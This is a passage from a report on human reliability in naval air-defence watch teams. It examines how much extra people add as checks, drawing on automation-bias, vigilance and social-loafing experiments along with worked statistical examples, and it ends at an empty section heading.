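Yang and Park have begun to estimate the values from data. They used errors made by student operators starting up a reactor on a simplified simulator, and looked at pairs of actions in the procedure. For each pair, they divided the number of trials in which both actions failed by the number in which the first failed, then calculated *a* from the result. The eight estimates they list range from 20% to 100%. Each rests on only one or two trials in which both actions failed, so any of them could easily be wrong.

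Yang and Park could not observe how often students would have failed the second action without dependence, so they assumed a rate of one in 1,000. If students fail some step half the time regardless of what came before, their method would yield a dependence of about 50% even though the true dependence is zero.

Their preliminary regression found about 26 percentage points less dependence when the two actions used different windows of the simulator's display. This is consistent with the concern about shared screens, but the same student took both actions, one after the other, so the result doesn't justify using that figure for two people in a combat information center.

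With a newer model from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, the analyst works out how the first failure changes the context in which the next person acts. This is more useful than asking how similar the two actions are. For example, when the identification supervisor accepts a wrong label, the tactical action officer sees it as a label that his specialist has already reviewed. An assessor could usefully write down such changes for each operator before choosing any number.

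### Why five opinions can count as fewer than two

People sometimes summarize a crew by its effective number, the number of fully independent people who would perform equally well. A standard formula calculates this number, but it applies to averages.

Suppose that five operators each estimate an aircraft's height and the crew uses the average. If their errors are unrelated, the variance of the average is one-fifth of the variance of a single estimate. If every pair of estimates has errors with a correlation of ρ, the variance shrinks less, and the five are worth

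*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent estimators. With ρ = 0.5, this is 5/3, or about 1.67. Adding more people never brings the number above 1/ρ, which in this case is two. The formula assumes that everyone is equally accurate, but it is a good corrective to the idea that five similar opinions are five pieces of evidence.

Using 1.67 as the exponent in *m*ⁿ does not give the chance that all five miss, because that chance depends on more than the correlation between pairs. For example, two crews could both have members who each miss 10% of errors, with a correlation of 0.5 between any two members' misses. A correlation of 0.5 is THERP's high dependence here, because *a* equals the correlation when both people have the same miss rate.

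On half the errors, the first crew's five members either all catch the error or all miss it. On the other half, they judge separately. The whole crew misses 5% of errors. In the second crew, every member catches the easy errors, but 18% of errors are hard, and each member separately misses 55% of those. The whole crew misses only 0.9% of errors. Using 1.67 as the exponent gives 2.2%, which is too low for the first crew and too high for the second.

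Averaging also gives too little weight to a well-informed person's estimate. If four operators put the chance that the track is a missile at 90%, and Red Crown, who has just heard the returning pilot on the radio, puts it at 5%, the average is 73%. A captain who took this as the crew's opinion might well fire, although one of the five had excellent evidence against firing.

### Estimating dependence from 100 planted errors

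Measuring dependence is better than guessing it. Swain and Guttmann preferred data to their own model, and recommended using records of how often a checker fails when the first person has failed and when the first person has not. Planted errors, which are known faults put into a display or exercise to see who detects them, can provide this data. The calculation fits in a small table, and this report discusses later how to run such a test safely.

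Suppose two operators separately watch the same exercise, which contains 100 planted errors. Each misses 30, including 21 that both miss.

| | Second operator missed | Second operator caught | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First operator missed | 21 | 9 | 30 |
| First operator caught | 9 | 61 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

If their misses were unrelated, they would both miss about 0.3 × 0.3 × 100 = 9 errors. The second operator misses 21 of the 30 errors that the first one missed, or 70%, but only 9 of the 70 that the first one caught, or 13%. Putting 70% into the general THERP formula gives

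*a* = (0.7 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3) = 0.57

which is slightly above the handbook's high level. Adding the second operator cuts the missed errors from 30 to 21, where an independent one would have cut them to 9.

A result this far from 9 would almost never happen by chance if the two operators were independent. The degree of dependence is much less certain. The 70% comes from only 30 errors, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 83%. Dependence is also harder to measure between very good operators. If each misses 2% of errors, an independent pair would both miss only one error in 2,500, so a test with 100 planted errors cannot distinguish that pair from a moderately dependent one.

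The table does not show why the two operators missed the same errors. At least three quite different explanations would produce exactly these numbers:

- The display hides about 20% of the errors, and each operator separately misses 13% of the rest.
- About 43% of the errors are hard, and each operator separately misses 70% of those and none of the others.
- The second operator learns the first one's verdict and adopts it 57% of the time, and otherwise judges independently.

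Operators can't have copied each other's verdicts if they had no contact, but in most exercises they will be sitting near each other. Operators need another source of information to catch hidden errors, training or a clearer display may help them catch hard ones, and they must judge separately to avoid copying.

The two explanations also lead to different predictions for a larger crew. If the display hides the errors, all five operators in a crew of five will miss the same 20 or so of the 100. If the errors are just hard to spot, all five will miss the same seven or so. An assessor could run the exercise with more people, but it would probably take less effort to sort the errors by type and make a separate table for each. If the excess of shared misses disappears within each type, the mixture of easy and difficult types was causing it.

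None of this says anything about kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

### Pairs of watchkeepers in the 1960s

Research on whether a second watchkeeper helps is older than networked displays. Bergum and Lehr's *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables* (1963) reports a series of experiments with inexperienced National Guard trainees, run for the US Army's air defense research unit at Fort Bliss. A trainee watched a circle of 20 red lamps that lit up one after another, and pressed a button when a lamp failed to light in its turn. Everyone could see the whole display, so the only difficulty was staying alert for 90 minutes.

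In the first experiment, 14 trainees worked alone. Seven pairs shared a booth and could talk about anything except the lamp failures, and another seven pairs could talk about those as well. There were 24 failures an hour. The pairs who could discuss the failures were scored jointly, and their scores stayed high for the whole 90 minutes. The trainees working alone detected significantly fewer failures after the first half-hour, and their performance did not recover.

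This is good evidence that two people who share what they see outperform one on a long, dull watch, but it does not test the independence formula. Two people who ignored each other would also have a better joint score than one person, because either could catch a failure that the other missed. Testing the formula would require comparing the pairs' score with 1 − *m*², the detection rate expected if their misses were independent.

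Bergum and Lehr also scored each member individually in the pairs who could not discuss the failures. These members did not do significantly better than trainees working alone, so having a partner present had no clear benefit by itself.

Two further experiments, one with 24 failures an hour and the other with six, each compared 20 trainees working alone with ten such pairs. Again, the paired trainees did not do significantly better. But when one partner did well, the other usually did too, with a rank correlation between partners' scores of 0.71 in one experiment and 0.77 in the other. Bergum and Lehr could not explain this as an artifact of the experiment, and suggested that effective pairing may depend on who works with whom.

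These correlations compare people's total scores, so we can't tell from them whether partners missed the same lamp failures. But similar scores within pairs are enough to reduce what a second person adds on average. Suppose that in half of all pairs both members miss 10% of failures, and in the other half both miss 50%. The average person misses 30%, so independence predicts that 9% of failures will get past both members. Even if partners' misses are unrelated within each pair, the actual average is 13%, because the poor pairs miss 25% and the good pairs miss 1%. Each experiment had only ten pairs, and trainees watching lamps differ greatly from a watch team in combat, but it is still worth checking whether partners in any real crew settle into the same level of attention.

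Bergum and Lehr also found that rest breaks improved detection among trainees who watched alone. Those who left the booth for ten minutes after each of the first two half-hours stayed at an almost constant high level of detection, and did significantly better than those who worked without a break. This held at both rates of lamp failure. When people miss errors because they are tired, a rest may provide much of the benefit of a second viewer.

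## Comparing crews with individuals when the automation is wrong

The National Guard trainees at Fort Bliss had to notice each lamp failure themselves. On a modern display, software flags most events and is usually right, so operators have less reason to keep looking. A second operator might make up for this, or might also wait for the software.

In the 1990s, the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier used flight simulators to test whether pairs resist automation's mistakes better than individuals do. They found no sign that pairs did, among either students or professional pilots. This is evidence against counting each additional operator as a check, but how strong it is depends on what the second person in each pair had to do.

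### How an automated aid leads people to miss things

The automation causes errors people would not otherwise make. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students each flew eight short simulated flights alone. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended what to do, while the other half had only the gauges and the map.

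The flights contained 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters had warned the students that this could happen, and had told them that the gauges and the map were always accurate, so anyone who checked them would have known what to do.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Skitka's discussion gives the first group's accuracy as 65%, although 2.44 misses out of six would be 59%. The difference between the groups is very large with either figure. The events were easy enough to see, so the students with the aid had evidently stopped watching for them.

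The aid still improved overall performance. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it, because they did better on the events it announced correctly. A commander who looked only at total scores would conclude that the aid had made people more reliable and miss how much worse they did when it failed.

The students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one followed none.

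On average, the students estimated that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so their errors did not come from thinking it was infallible. Those who thought it often gave wrong instructions made fewer errors (Skitka's text reverses this relationship, but her table of correlations is clear). Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors, especially by following wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66). They answered these questions after the flights, so some may have been explaining their mistakes to themselves.

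The five operators see a friendly fighter labeled as a missile, which is like getting one of the aid's wrong instructions. The equivalent of an unannounced event would be a real missile that the software never flagged.

### What a second student added

Skitka's next experiment used the same simulator and a similar aid. Forty-eight students flew alone and another 96 flew as 48 pairs. Each individual and each pair made four flights, during which the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

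The experimenters randomly assigned one member of each pair to be the pilot and the other the co-pilot, and told both they were responsible for monitoring the display. The pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, which stood in for a real co-pilot's navigation and radio duties.

Skitka saw reasons to expect that working in a crew could either help or hurt. Working alongside someone can make people do more of what they already tend to do, which would help if they tend to watch their instruments. But another person's presence can also distract people or encourage social loafing.

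Crew size made no significant difference to either kind of error. Across pairs and individuals, crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Skitka's *Automation bias and errors* (2000), the journal version, reports in its abstract that teams and solo performers were "equally likely" to make both kinds of error.

Pairs should have done much better if their members had been independent checks. The average crew missed about 31% of the six unannounced events. If two people each missed 31% independently, they would both miss 9.5% of the events, or 0.57 of the six. Crews also followed 54% of the wrong instructions. If either member could have stopped the pilot from acting, independent pairs would have followed about 29%.

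| Errors out of six chances | Average in the experiment | Two independent people |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced events missed | 1.85 | 0.57 |
| Wrong instructions followed | 3.25 | 1.76 |

The right-hand column is calculated as if all six events were equally easy to miss, which is unlikely. But differences in difficulty would have to be extreme to explain the gap. If people missed two of the unannounced events 10% of the time, two 30% of the time and two 52% of the time, two people watching separately would both miss about 0.74 events instead of 0.57, which is still far below 1.85. Students without the aid had also caught nearly all such events in the earlier experiment, so probably none of them were invisible.

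### How small a benefit the experiment could have missed

A non-significant result doesn't establish that two groups are equal. Skitka's report gives only averages that combine pairs and individuals, but its standard deviations allow a rough estimate of the uncertainty. With 48 pairs and 48 individuals, the difference between their average numbers of missed events would be uncertain by about 0.7 in either direction. The uncertainty is slightly larger for wrong instructions.

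The experiment would therefore have had roughly a 90% chance of detecting the full benefit of an independent second person, which is about 1.3 fewer missed events. It would probably have failed to detect a benefit half that size. We can be fairly confident that these pairs did not perform like two independent watchers, but we can't conclude that the second student was useless.

The co-pilots' arithmetic task makes this distinction more important. If the four flights were as long as those in the earlier experiment, the 75 problems came to one every 27 seconds. Co-pilots did not have to finish them all, but the problems gave them plenty to look at besides the display. Suppose a co-pilot was watching the display during only a quarter of the unannounced events, and his misses were otherwise unrelated to the pilot's. The crew would then miss an average of 1.53 of the six events, about 0.3 fewer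 than one person would. That difference is too small for the experiment to detect reliably.

On this account, the co-pilot was busy and shared no bias with the pilot. The distinction matters to a commander, who can relieve a busy operator of other work but can't as easily change an assumption two people share.

The buttons created another difficulty, because a co-pilot who noticed an unannounced event had to tell the pilot, who then had to respond. In the earlier experiment, a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody acted. If this was still the case, the pair had only ten seconds to notice the event, talk and respond. A co-pilot's detection did not count if the co-pilot kept quiet or spoke too late.

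The same arrangement may have made wrong instructions harder to stop. A pilot could press the button as soon as the instruction appeared, before the co-pilot had compared it with the gauges. The experiment recorded the pilot's actions but not the co-pilot's beliefs, so we don't know how many wrong instructions the co-pilots recognized. The figure of 1.76 is based on the assumption that every co-pilot who recognized a wrong instruction would have had time to prevent the response.

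The five operators could have this problem too. Red Crown may know within seconds that the track is a returning fighter, but this protects the pilot only if the warning reaches the missile systems supervisor before he fires.

The students, though, had an important advantage over a crew looking at a fused track. Each pair shared one screen, but it showed the accurate gauges and map alongside the aid's messages, so either person could have caught an error by looking at another part of the screen. The five operators would have to check a schedule, a radio or a raw radar return. If people overlook contradictory evidence a few inches away, they may well overlook it on another console.

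However, the participants were students earning course credit, with five minutes' practice and little at stake, so it would be unwise to apply their error rates to a warship's crew.

### Whether people disbelieve the evidence or don't look at it

A second person is more likely to help if the first failed to look at the evidence. If people generally look at it and believe the computer anyway, a second person would probably make the same choice.

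Skitka tried to separate these explanations by giving 70 other students the conflicting evidence in writing. The students imagined that they were flying an airliner and had heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer indicated a fire in the first engine and recommended shutting it down, but the gauges showed that the first engine was normal and the second was failing. Each student chose which engine to turn off in 18 versions of the story, which varied the stated reliability of the computer and of the gauges, and the distance to the nearest airport.

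The students did not prefer the computer overall. They mostly followed the more reliable source, and when both were equally reliable, they did not significantly favor either. The distance to the airport made no measurable difference. Skitka concluded that people follow wrong instructions because they don't check other information, not because they see it and discount it.

This conclusion deserves only moderate weight. The students saw both pieces of evidence, were told how reliable each was, and had no time pressure. Operators seldom know that a label is right 80% of the time, and they may discount a gauge or a radio call more readily when they have to judge its reliability themselves.

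Another possible explanation for the errors in the simulator is that some students preferred acting to waiting, whatever the source of the advice. The aid's wrong instructions always called for an action, while the gauges usually implied that students should do nothing or something else. The engine story could not test this explanation because both sources recommended shutting down an engine. An air defense crew faces the same two influences when a hostile label supports firing and the contrary evidence supports holding fire.

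The average also hid differences between people. Students' scores clustered in two groups, one following the computer in around 12 of the 18 choices and the other following the gauges in around 12. Two people who both lean toward the computer would make a poorer pair than one who leans toward the computer and one who leans toward the gauges. It would be hard to select people by this tendency. Skitka gave the students two sets of personality scales and found only one significant correlation, a weak one between closed-mindedness and following the computer, which could be chance given the number of scales.

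### Training people to verify

In the experiment with pairs, Skitka tested whether telling people to check the aid would correct their failure to do so. Skitka told one group of crews that they could verify the aid's instructions and another that they must. A third group also learned about automation bias, including the two kinds of error it causes and how to prevent them. For half the crews, the screen showed the word "Verify" with every instruction.

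Crews taught about automation bias followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those told they could verify and 3.31 for those told they must. The on-screen prompt had no detectable effect. Skitka concluded that explaining the bias reduced these errors, but ordering people to verify did not.

The evidence that the explanation worked better than the ordinary instructions is fairly convincing, but the data do not clearly show that it worked better than a firm order to verify. If each group had 32 crews, the reported standard deviations make the first gap, between 2.59 and 3.84, about three standard errors. The second, between 2.59 and 3.31, is only about one and a half, which could easily be chance.

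None of the training reduced the number of unannounced events that crews missed. This makes sense, because an instruction from the aid gives crews something specific to verify, but nothing prompts them to look for an unannounced event. They have to keep scanning the gauges to catch it. Training a watch team to question hostile labels might therefore do little to help it find a missile that the software has not flagged.

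The prompt's failure is not very surprising either. It appeared with both correct and incorrect instructions, so students could not use it to tell which ones to doubt. Even the crews who had learned about the bias followed 43% of the incorrect instructions.

### Professional pilots and a false engine fire

Mosier (2001), in *Aircrews and automation bias*, tested professional crews in a simulated cockpit and found that automation bias persisted, even though pilots have more experience than students and practice working together. Neither training about the bias nor prompts to verify had any effect. The best predictors of how pilots did were their performance on a comparison flight and the importance of the event.

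The training result may mean that the benefit among students was smaller than it looked. A short explanation may also add little for professional pilots, who have already had a lot of training in checking their instruments.

The study of pilots is weaker evidence on whether crews outperform individuals. Skitka describes a companion study at NASA's Ames Research Center, apparently this one, that tested only two-person crews. Mosier's abstract nonetheless describes bias persisting in crews "compared with solo performers." If so, that comparison must rely on solo pilots from earlier studies, who may have differed in experience or faced different events. The study shows that professional crews make these errors, but not that they make them as often as a solo pilot would.

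One event was a false warning of an engine fire. In earlier studies, some pilots later remembered seeing indications of a fire that were not there, which Mosier calls phantom memory. She found the same thing in crews.

If a second operator remembers a sign of fire besides the warning, the memory may come from the warning itself, so it is not necessarily separate confirmation. Likewise, accident investigators cannot find out what information a crew had by asking each member what they saw. The recorded data may contradict all of them, as it did with the reports that Flight 655 was descending.

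### Two pilots looking at the same instruments

Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, used eye-tracking glasses to measure how a second person's attention changes when the automation takes over, which neither Skitka's experiment nor the abstract of Mosier's explains. Seventeen Boeing 737 crews from two British airlines each flew four arrivals toward London Heathrow in a full-motion simulator. Each pilot flew once with the autopilot on and once with it off, and monitored once under each condition.

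Jarvis compared how long the pilots looked at two displays during 375 seconds of each flight. The attitude display shows whether the aircraft's nose is up or down and whether its wings are level. The navigation display shows its course.

| Average seconds spent looking | Autopilot off | Autopilot on |
|---|---|---|
| Flying pilot, attitude display | 212.8 | 47.8 |
| Monitoring pilot, attitude display | 58.5 | 39.8 |
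| Flying pilot, navigation display | 18.0 | 52.5 |
| Monitoring pilot, navigation display | 36.4 | 50.5 |

With the autopilot on, the flying pilot looked at the attitude display far less. The monitoring pilot also looked at it less, and so did not make up for the change. Both turned more attention to navigation, and the differences between them largely disappeared.

If the pilots timed their glances independently, at least one of them would have been looking at the attitude display about 63% of the time with the autopilot off, but only 22% of the time with it on. Deliberately alternating could raise these figures somewhat, and looking at the same moments would lower them. Jarvis's totals don't show which of these happened.

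His account of attention suggests why the two behaved alike. People look at an instrument more when it is conspicuous, when they expect it to show something new and when the information is valuable, and less when looking takes effort. Two pilots with the same training, displays and autopilot have much the same reasons to look in the same place, even if neither influences the other.

Jarvis did not plant any faults, so the study does not show that the crews would have missed one. Paying less attention to the attitude display may be sensible when the autopilot is controlling attitude. But these pilots averaged about 8,500 flying hours, so inexperience is unlikely to explain their parallel attention.

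Official guidance does not clearly prevent it. The US Federal Aviation Administration makes both pilots responsible for the flight path at all times, but Jarvis found no explicit guidance on how they should divide their attention to navigation. The British regulator advises pilots to monitor the instruments as they would when flying manually, which Jarvis thinks may be unrealistic. A watch team could end up in a similar position if five people are responsible for the same track and have not agreed who looks at what.

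### What airline flights add

Accident investigators often find that crews failed to monitor properly. NASA's *Flight Path Monitoring* slides cite a 1994 review by the US National Transportation Safety Board that found inadequate monitoring in 31 of 37 accidents. A 1998 Flight Safety Foundation study put the share at 63%.

These percentages do not measure how often a second pilot catches an error, because accident reviews leave out flights on which somebody noticed the problem in time. Jarvis also objects that investigators have usually had no record of where the pilots were looking, and have inferred poor monitoring from the crew missing something. That inference assumes that adequate monitoring would have caught it.

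Routine flights provide a better sample of how crews carry out these checks, which Dismukes and Berman (2010) studied in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*. In an article for the Flight Safety Foundation, they describe observing 60 flights by three airlines from two countries. They recorded deviations in aircraft control, navigation, communication and planning because checklists and monitoring are partly meant to catch such errors.

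According to the NASA slides, each flight had between one and 19 deviations from standard checklist and monitoring procedures. Many were probably harmless, but the second pilot provides a check by following these procedures. An organization that counts the second pilot as a full check assumes a standard of checking that its crews may not meet.

Field observers can record only the deviations they notice, and pilots may be more careful with an observer in the cockpit. Observers also cannot measure what the second pilot adds, because airlines don't fly the same routes with one pilot for comparison.

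Even a precise catch rate from airline flights would probably overstate how often a watch team catches a wrong label. When a pilot sets the wrong altitude, a colleague who heard the controller's instruction already knows the correct one.

### From two people to five

Skitka and Mosier's experiments tested no team larger than two people. Saying that larger teams show the same automation bias is therefore an extrapolation, and whether it holds depends on why the second person did not help.

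Skitka cites research by Harkins and Szymanski in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors at detecting brief flashes as they did alone. But the participants had no automated aid, so the result concerns shared effort, not reliance on a machine.

The table extends three possible explanations from pairs to crews of five. Its figures are based on a person working alone who misses, on average, 1.85 of six unannounced events, and on the assumption that anyone who notices an event can get the crew to respond.

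| Explanation | Missed by two people | Missed by five people |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone misses the same events | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| Each added person watches a quarter of the time, with otherwise unrelated misses | 1.53 | 0.87 |
| Everyone watches throughout, with unrelated misses | 0.57 | 0.02 |

Skitka's data are hard to reconcile with the last row, but cannot reliably distinguish the first two. The difference between those two rows is about 0.3 events for pairs and almost one for crews of five. An experiment with larger crews could therefore show whether the extra people are missing the same things or are just too busy to look.

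Such an experiment would need to record what each person noticed as well as what the crew did. Otherwise, a crew in which four people saw the error but nobody told the pilot would get the same score as a crew in which nobody saw it.

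## Checking whether shared responsibility lowers each operator's effort

When nobody in a crew objects to a wrong label, some operators may have checked it less carefully because their crewmates were checking too (social loafing), and others may have noticed the error but waited for someone else to act (diffusion of responsibility).

Suppose Red Crown knows that four other people have the missile track on their screens. This could keep him from warning the captain in two ways. He might not bother to open the flight schedule, which is loafing. Or he might open it, see that a fighter is due, and say nothing because he assumes that the tactical action officer must already know, which is diffusion of responsibility.

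An assessor needs to distinguish loafing from diffusion of responsibility, because ordering a crew to speak up will help little if nobody has looked. This requires knowing what each operator looked at, what he concluded and whether he told anyone. Console logs or eye tracking can show where operators looked, and during an exercise each operator can also record his conclusion privately. Operators who open fewer sources in a group than they do alone are loafing. If they open just as many and privately record the error, but object less often, the likelier explanation is diffusion of responsibility.

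Sharing responsibility can reduce effort. *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations* describes an experiment by Alnuaimi and colleagues in which 140 people in 32 teams brainstormed using group software. Diffusion of responsibility was one of the factors that linked larger teams to more loafing. An operator who feels less responsible for a track may well look at it less.

### From rope pulling to control rooms

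Research on loafing began with Max Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer, who in 1913 published measurements of people pulling a rope. *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)* (Bertović, 2016) reports that people pulled 7% below their potential in pairs, 15% below in threes and up to 51% below in groups of eight. Some of this loss could have come from poor coordination, since people waste effort when they pull at different moments. In 1974, Ingham and colleagues had people pull alone while believing that others were pulling with them. They still pulled less hard, so at least part of the loss came from lower motivation.

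The idea of diffusion of responsibility comes from John Darley and Bibb Latané's research on bystanders in the late 1960s. They staged an emergency over an intercom, and people were less likely to go for help if they thought others could hear it too.

A later theory by Karau and Williams holds that people work hard on a shared task if they expect their effort to affect the group's result and the result to bring them something they value. They would therefore loaf less when somebody can identify their contribution, or when nobody else can make the same contribution. If they expect a colleague to do badly on a task they care about, they may work harder than they would alone, which psychologists call social compensation.

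### Counting checks in a simulated chemical plant

Psychologists at the Technical University of Berlin built a task that measures loafing directly. Participants run part of a simulated chemical plant. They order chemicals using mental arithmetic, exchange coolant by opening and closing valves, and monitor an automated controller. The controller displays its diagnosis of a reaction chamber, such as a high temperature, and its planned response. To check the diagnosis, participants click two buttons that reveal the raw measurements. The computer logs every click, so the experimenters can see how often someone checks, even when the controller is right.

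Manzey, Boehme and Schöbel used this kind of task in 2013 to compare people working alone with people who believed they had a partner. Bertović reports that those with a partner checked less and were more likely to miss an unexpected failure. The drop in checking was smaller among participants who expected individual feedback. In a related study, Marold found that people worked harder when she told them their partner might be slacking.

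These experiments did not establish whether a pair would catch more than one person would, because people working alone already checked almost everything. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, therefore compared pairs with individuals. Their 36 participants, all but one students, each monitored 144 diagnoses over about 48 minutes. Those in the shared condition met their partners, then sat on either side of a partition without talking. The experimenters told them that only the team's result would count and that either partner's check would count for both. The two computers were not really connected, but the experimenters later combined the partners' logs.

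| | Full checks out of 144 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112.28 | 78% |
| One person with a partner | 84.56 | 59% |
| Both partners combined | 125.00 | 87% |

People with a partner made about a quarter fewer checks than people working alone. They also checked slightly less as the session went on, while people working alone checked slightly more. The controller never failed during the experiment, so the reduced checking was loafing rather than diffusion of responsibility for acting on a known error. The two groups did not differ significantly in how motivated or liable they said they felt, so a commander probably couldn't detect loafing by asking the crew.

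Cymek and colleagues' data don't establish their conclusion that loafing can fully cancel the gain from a second person. The difference between the pairs' 125 checks and the lone participants' 112 was not statistically significant. But if both partners had checked as often as people working alone, and had chosen independently which diagnoses to check, they would have covered only about 137 of the 144. The pairs' 13 extra checks were therefore about half of the possible gain of 25.

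The reported test implies that the pairs' gain of 13 checks was uncertain by about 19 in either direction, so the true difference could be anything from a small loss to the full benefit. The test also seems to have counted each pair's score twice, once for each member, which would make the real uncertainty larger. The evidence that individuals checked less is fairly good, but the experiment can't settle whether two people were better than one.

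### When a 25% drop cancels the second person

Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two further experiments, this time with automation failures for participants to detect. People who shared the monitoring and expected to be evaluated only as a team made significantly fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even with both partners' detections combined, pairs did no better than individuals.

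A loss of 25% per person does not usually cancel the benefit of having two people. Let *p* be the share of failures that someone catches alone. Each partner then catches 0.75*p*, and if their misses are unrelated, the pair catches

1 − (1 − 0.75*p*)²

This equals *p* only when *p* is about 0.89. The table shows how the loss affects operators of different ability.

| One person alone | Two people, no loafing | Two people, each catching 25% fewer |
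|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 61% |
| 70% | 91% | 77% |
| 78% | 95% | 83% |
| 89% | 99% | 89% |
| 95% | 99.8% | 92% |

In the 2016 study, participants working alone fully checked 78% of the diagnoses. If people working alone also catch 78% of failures, two people who each make less effort because they share the task should together still catch about 83%, provided their misses are independent. This could be consistent with Cymek's result for several reasons. Her lone participants may have caught nearly 90% or more, or the experiments may have been too small to detect a gain of five percentage points. Partners may also have tended to miss the same failures. If people working alone catch 78%, a correlation of only about 0.2 between partners' misses would remove the gain.

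The bottom row matters more for a warship. Loafing does the most harm when an operator working alone would miss little, because a partner then has little to add. If a very good operator slackens by a quarter because he has a partner, the two will catch less than he would have caught alone.

Individual feedback made a large difference. Participants who expected to receive it after the experiment checked the automation and found failures about as well as people working alone, and pairs then did better than individuals. Because the feedback came only after the task, expecting it must have changed their behavior. Commanders could use the same method fairly easily, because a modern console can record which tracks an operator examined.

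### Whether a larger crew could do worse than one person

Scott Sagan argued in 2004 that adding guards could make nuclear facilities less secure. One of his reasons was shirking, in which people neglect a duty because they expect others to do it. Cymek and colleagues describe his illustration, in which each added person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15%. In this example, crews of two or three still do better than one person, but larger crews eventually do worse.

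The following version reproduces that pattern. It assumes that someone working alone catches 90% of errors, that each added person lowers everyone's catch rate by 15 percentage points, and that each person's misses are independent of the others'.

| Crew size | Each person catches | Crew catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 75% | 93.8% |
| 3 | 60% | 93.6% |
| 4 | 45% | 90.8% |
| 5 | 30% | 83.2% |

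The result depends on effort continuing to fall as the crew grows. In Ingham and colleagues' rope experiments, effort stopped falling after three people. If misses were unrelated, a crew of five would catch 99% if each person's rate stayed at 60% in crews of three or more, and a crew of eight would catch about 99% even with Ringelmann's loss of 51%. The Berlin researchers tested only pairs, so their work provides no evidence that a larger crew does worse than one person.

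John Carroll made a related point in the same year, in a passage Bertović quotes. He said that people act on their beliefs about what others are doing, so independence among them breaks down quickly. This seems a stronger objection than Sagan's illustration to counting each operator as an independent check, because it applies even if effort does not keep falling with each added operator.

When operators all rely on one display, loafing may matter less than the errors the display hides. In the earlier example of a display that hides 30% of errors, five diligent viewers miss 30.2% of all errors. If each catches a quarter fewer of the visible errors, they miss only 31.7%. With two viewers, the same drop raises the share missed from 36.3% to 45.8%, because there are fewer people to catch what another misses.

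Loafing does much more harm in the one person who has separate information. If Red Crown's schedule can expose every hidden error and everyone works as hard as they would alone, the five miss 9.2%. If everyone slackens by a quarter, they miss 15.9%, almost entirely because Red Crown consults the schedule less often and nobody else has it. According to Karau and Williams's theory, people should loaf less when they know their contribution is unique. That may reduce the problem here, but only if Red Crown knows that the others can't see what he sees.

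### One inspector after another

Partners in the chemical plant monitored the same automation at the same time, but people on a watch team often work in sequence, with the identification supervisor assessing a track before the tactical action officer does. The second person's effort seems to depend mostly on whether they can see the first person's answer and how good that answer usually is.

*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) summarizes two experiments that Cymek and Manzey published in 2022. Participants checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. When the second person could not see the first person's verdicts, neither reduced their effort. A second person who received verdicts from a highly reliable partner checked much less, but the first person did not. In both experiments, the pairs still found more defects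 than people working alone.

For the 2024 study, Cymek removed the other jobs and had people search simulated mammograms for the letter E. Only 10% of the 320 images contained an E, and many others contained a distracting F. Participants moved a small window to sharpen parts of the blurred images, so Cymek could record how much they searched and for how long.

In the first experiment, 60 people worked either alone or in pairs in which the second inspector could not see the first one's marks. Inspectors in pairs searched for as long as those working alone and covered as much of each image. People working alone found 39.8% of the targets, and pairs found 70.9% between them. Two people searching independently, each with the lone inspectors' detection rate, would have found about 64%.

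The pairs' misses were close to independent, which is a good result for a second viewer, but the results don't show that working in pairs made people's misses complement each other. First inspectors found 49.7% of the targets and second inspectors found 45.6%. Two independent people with those rates would together find 72.6%, and the pairs found slightly less. They beat the prediction of 64% because their members individually found more than the lone inspectors did, a difference that could be chance. The paired inspectors were also strangers who could not communicate, and every target was present in the images. Neither condition may hold for a crew looking at a wrong label.

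In a second experiment, with 57 people, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from the first but that Cymek had scripted. Every target was marked correctly in the first three-quarters of the images, but none of the last nine targets was marked. Second inspectors spent an average of 7.0 seconds on each image, first inspectors 8.9, and people working alone 7.6. Only the difference between first and second inspectors was significant. Second inspectors found an average of 3.05 of the last nine targets and people working alone found 3.21, so there was no clear loss.

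Second inspectors also raised fewer false alarms, averaging 0.42 over the session compared with 1.58 for people working alone. They may have needed stronger evidence before adding a mark that their reliable colleague had not made. In an air defense crew, such caution would reduce needless objections, but it might also keep an operator from raising a correct one.

All the scripted marks were correct, so the experiment tested whether people find what a colleague has overlooked. It did not test whether they reject a colleague's mistake, which the five operators would have to do with the missile label.

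Bertović tested people closer to professional work. In her first experiment, 23 trainees in industrial inspection and six researchers searched ultrasound images of copper canisters for spent nuclear fuel. Each did the task twice, once believing they were working alone and once that a colleague would repeat the inspection afterwards. Their detection rates did not differ significantly between the two conditions. But they missed only about one of the 37 flaws in either condition, so any loafing would have been hard to detect.

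Her second experiment examined the person who checks afterwards. Participants who were told that their predecessor was very experienced did not put in less effort, and Bertović reports that they did better. According to Cymek, that predecessor had found only 66% of the flaws, so participants could see that he was fallible. In an earlier study by Conte and Jacobs, people checking transcripts missed more errors after a reliable checker, but not after an unreliable one. A colleague's record seems to matter more than his reputation, so a label that is nearly always right gives the next operator reason to check less carefully.

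### Searching as long but finding less

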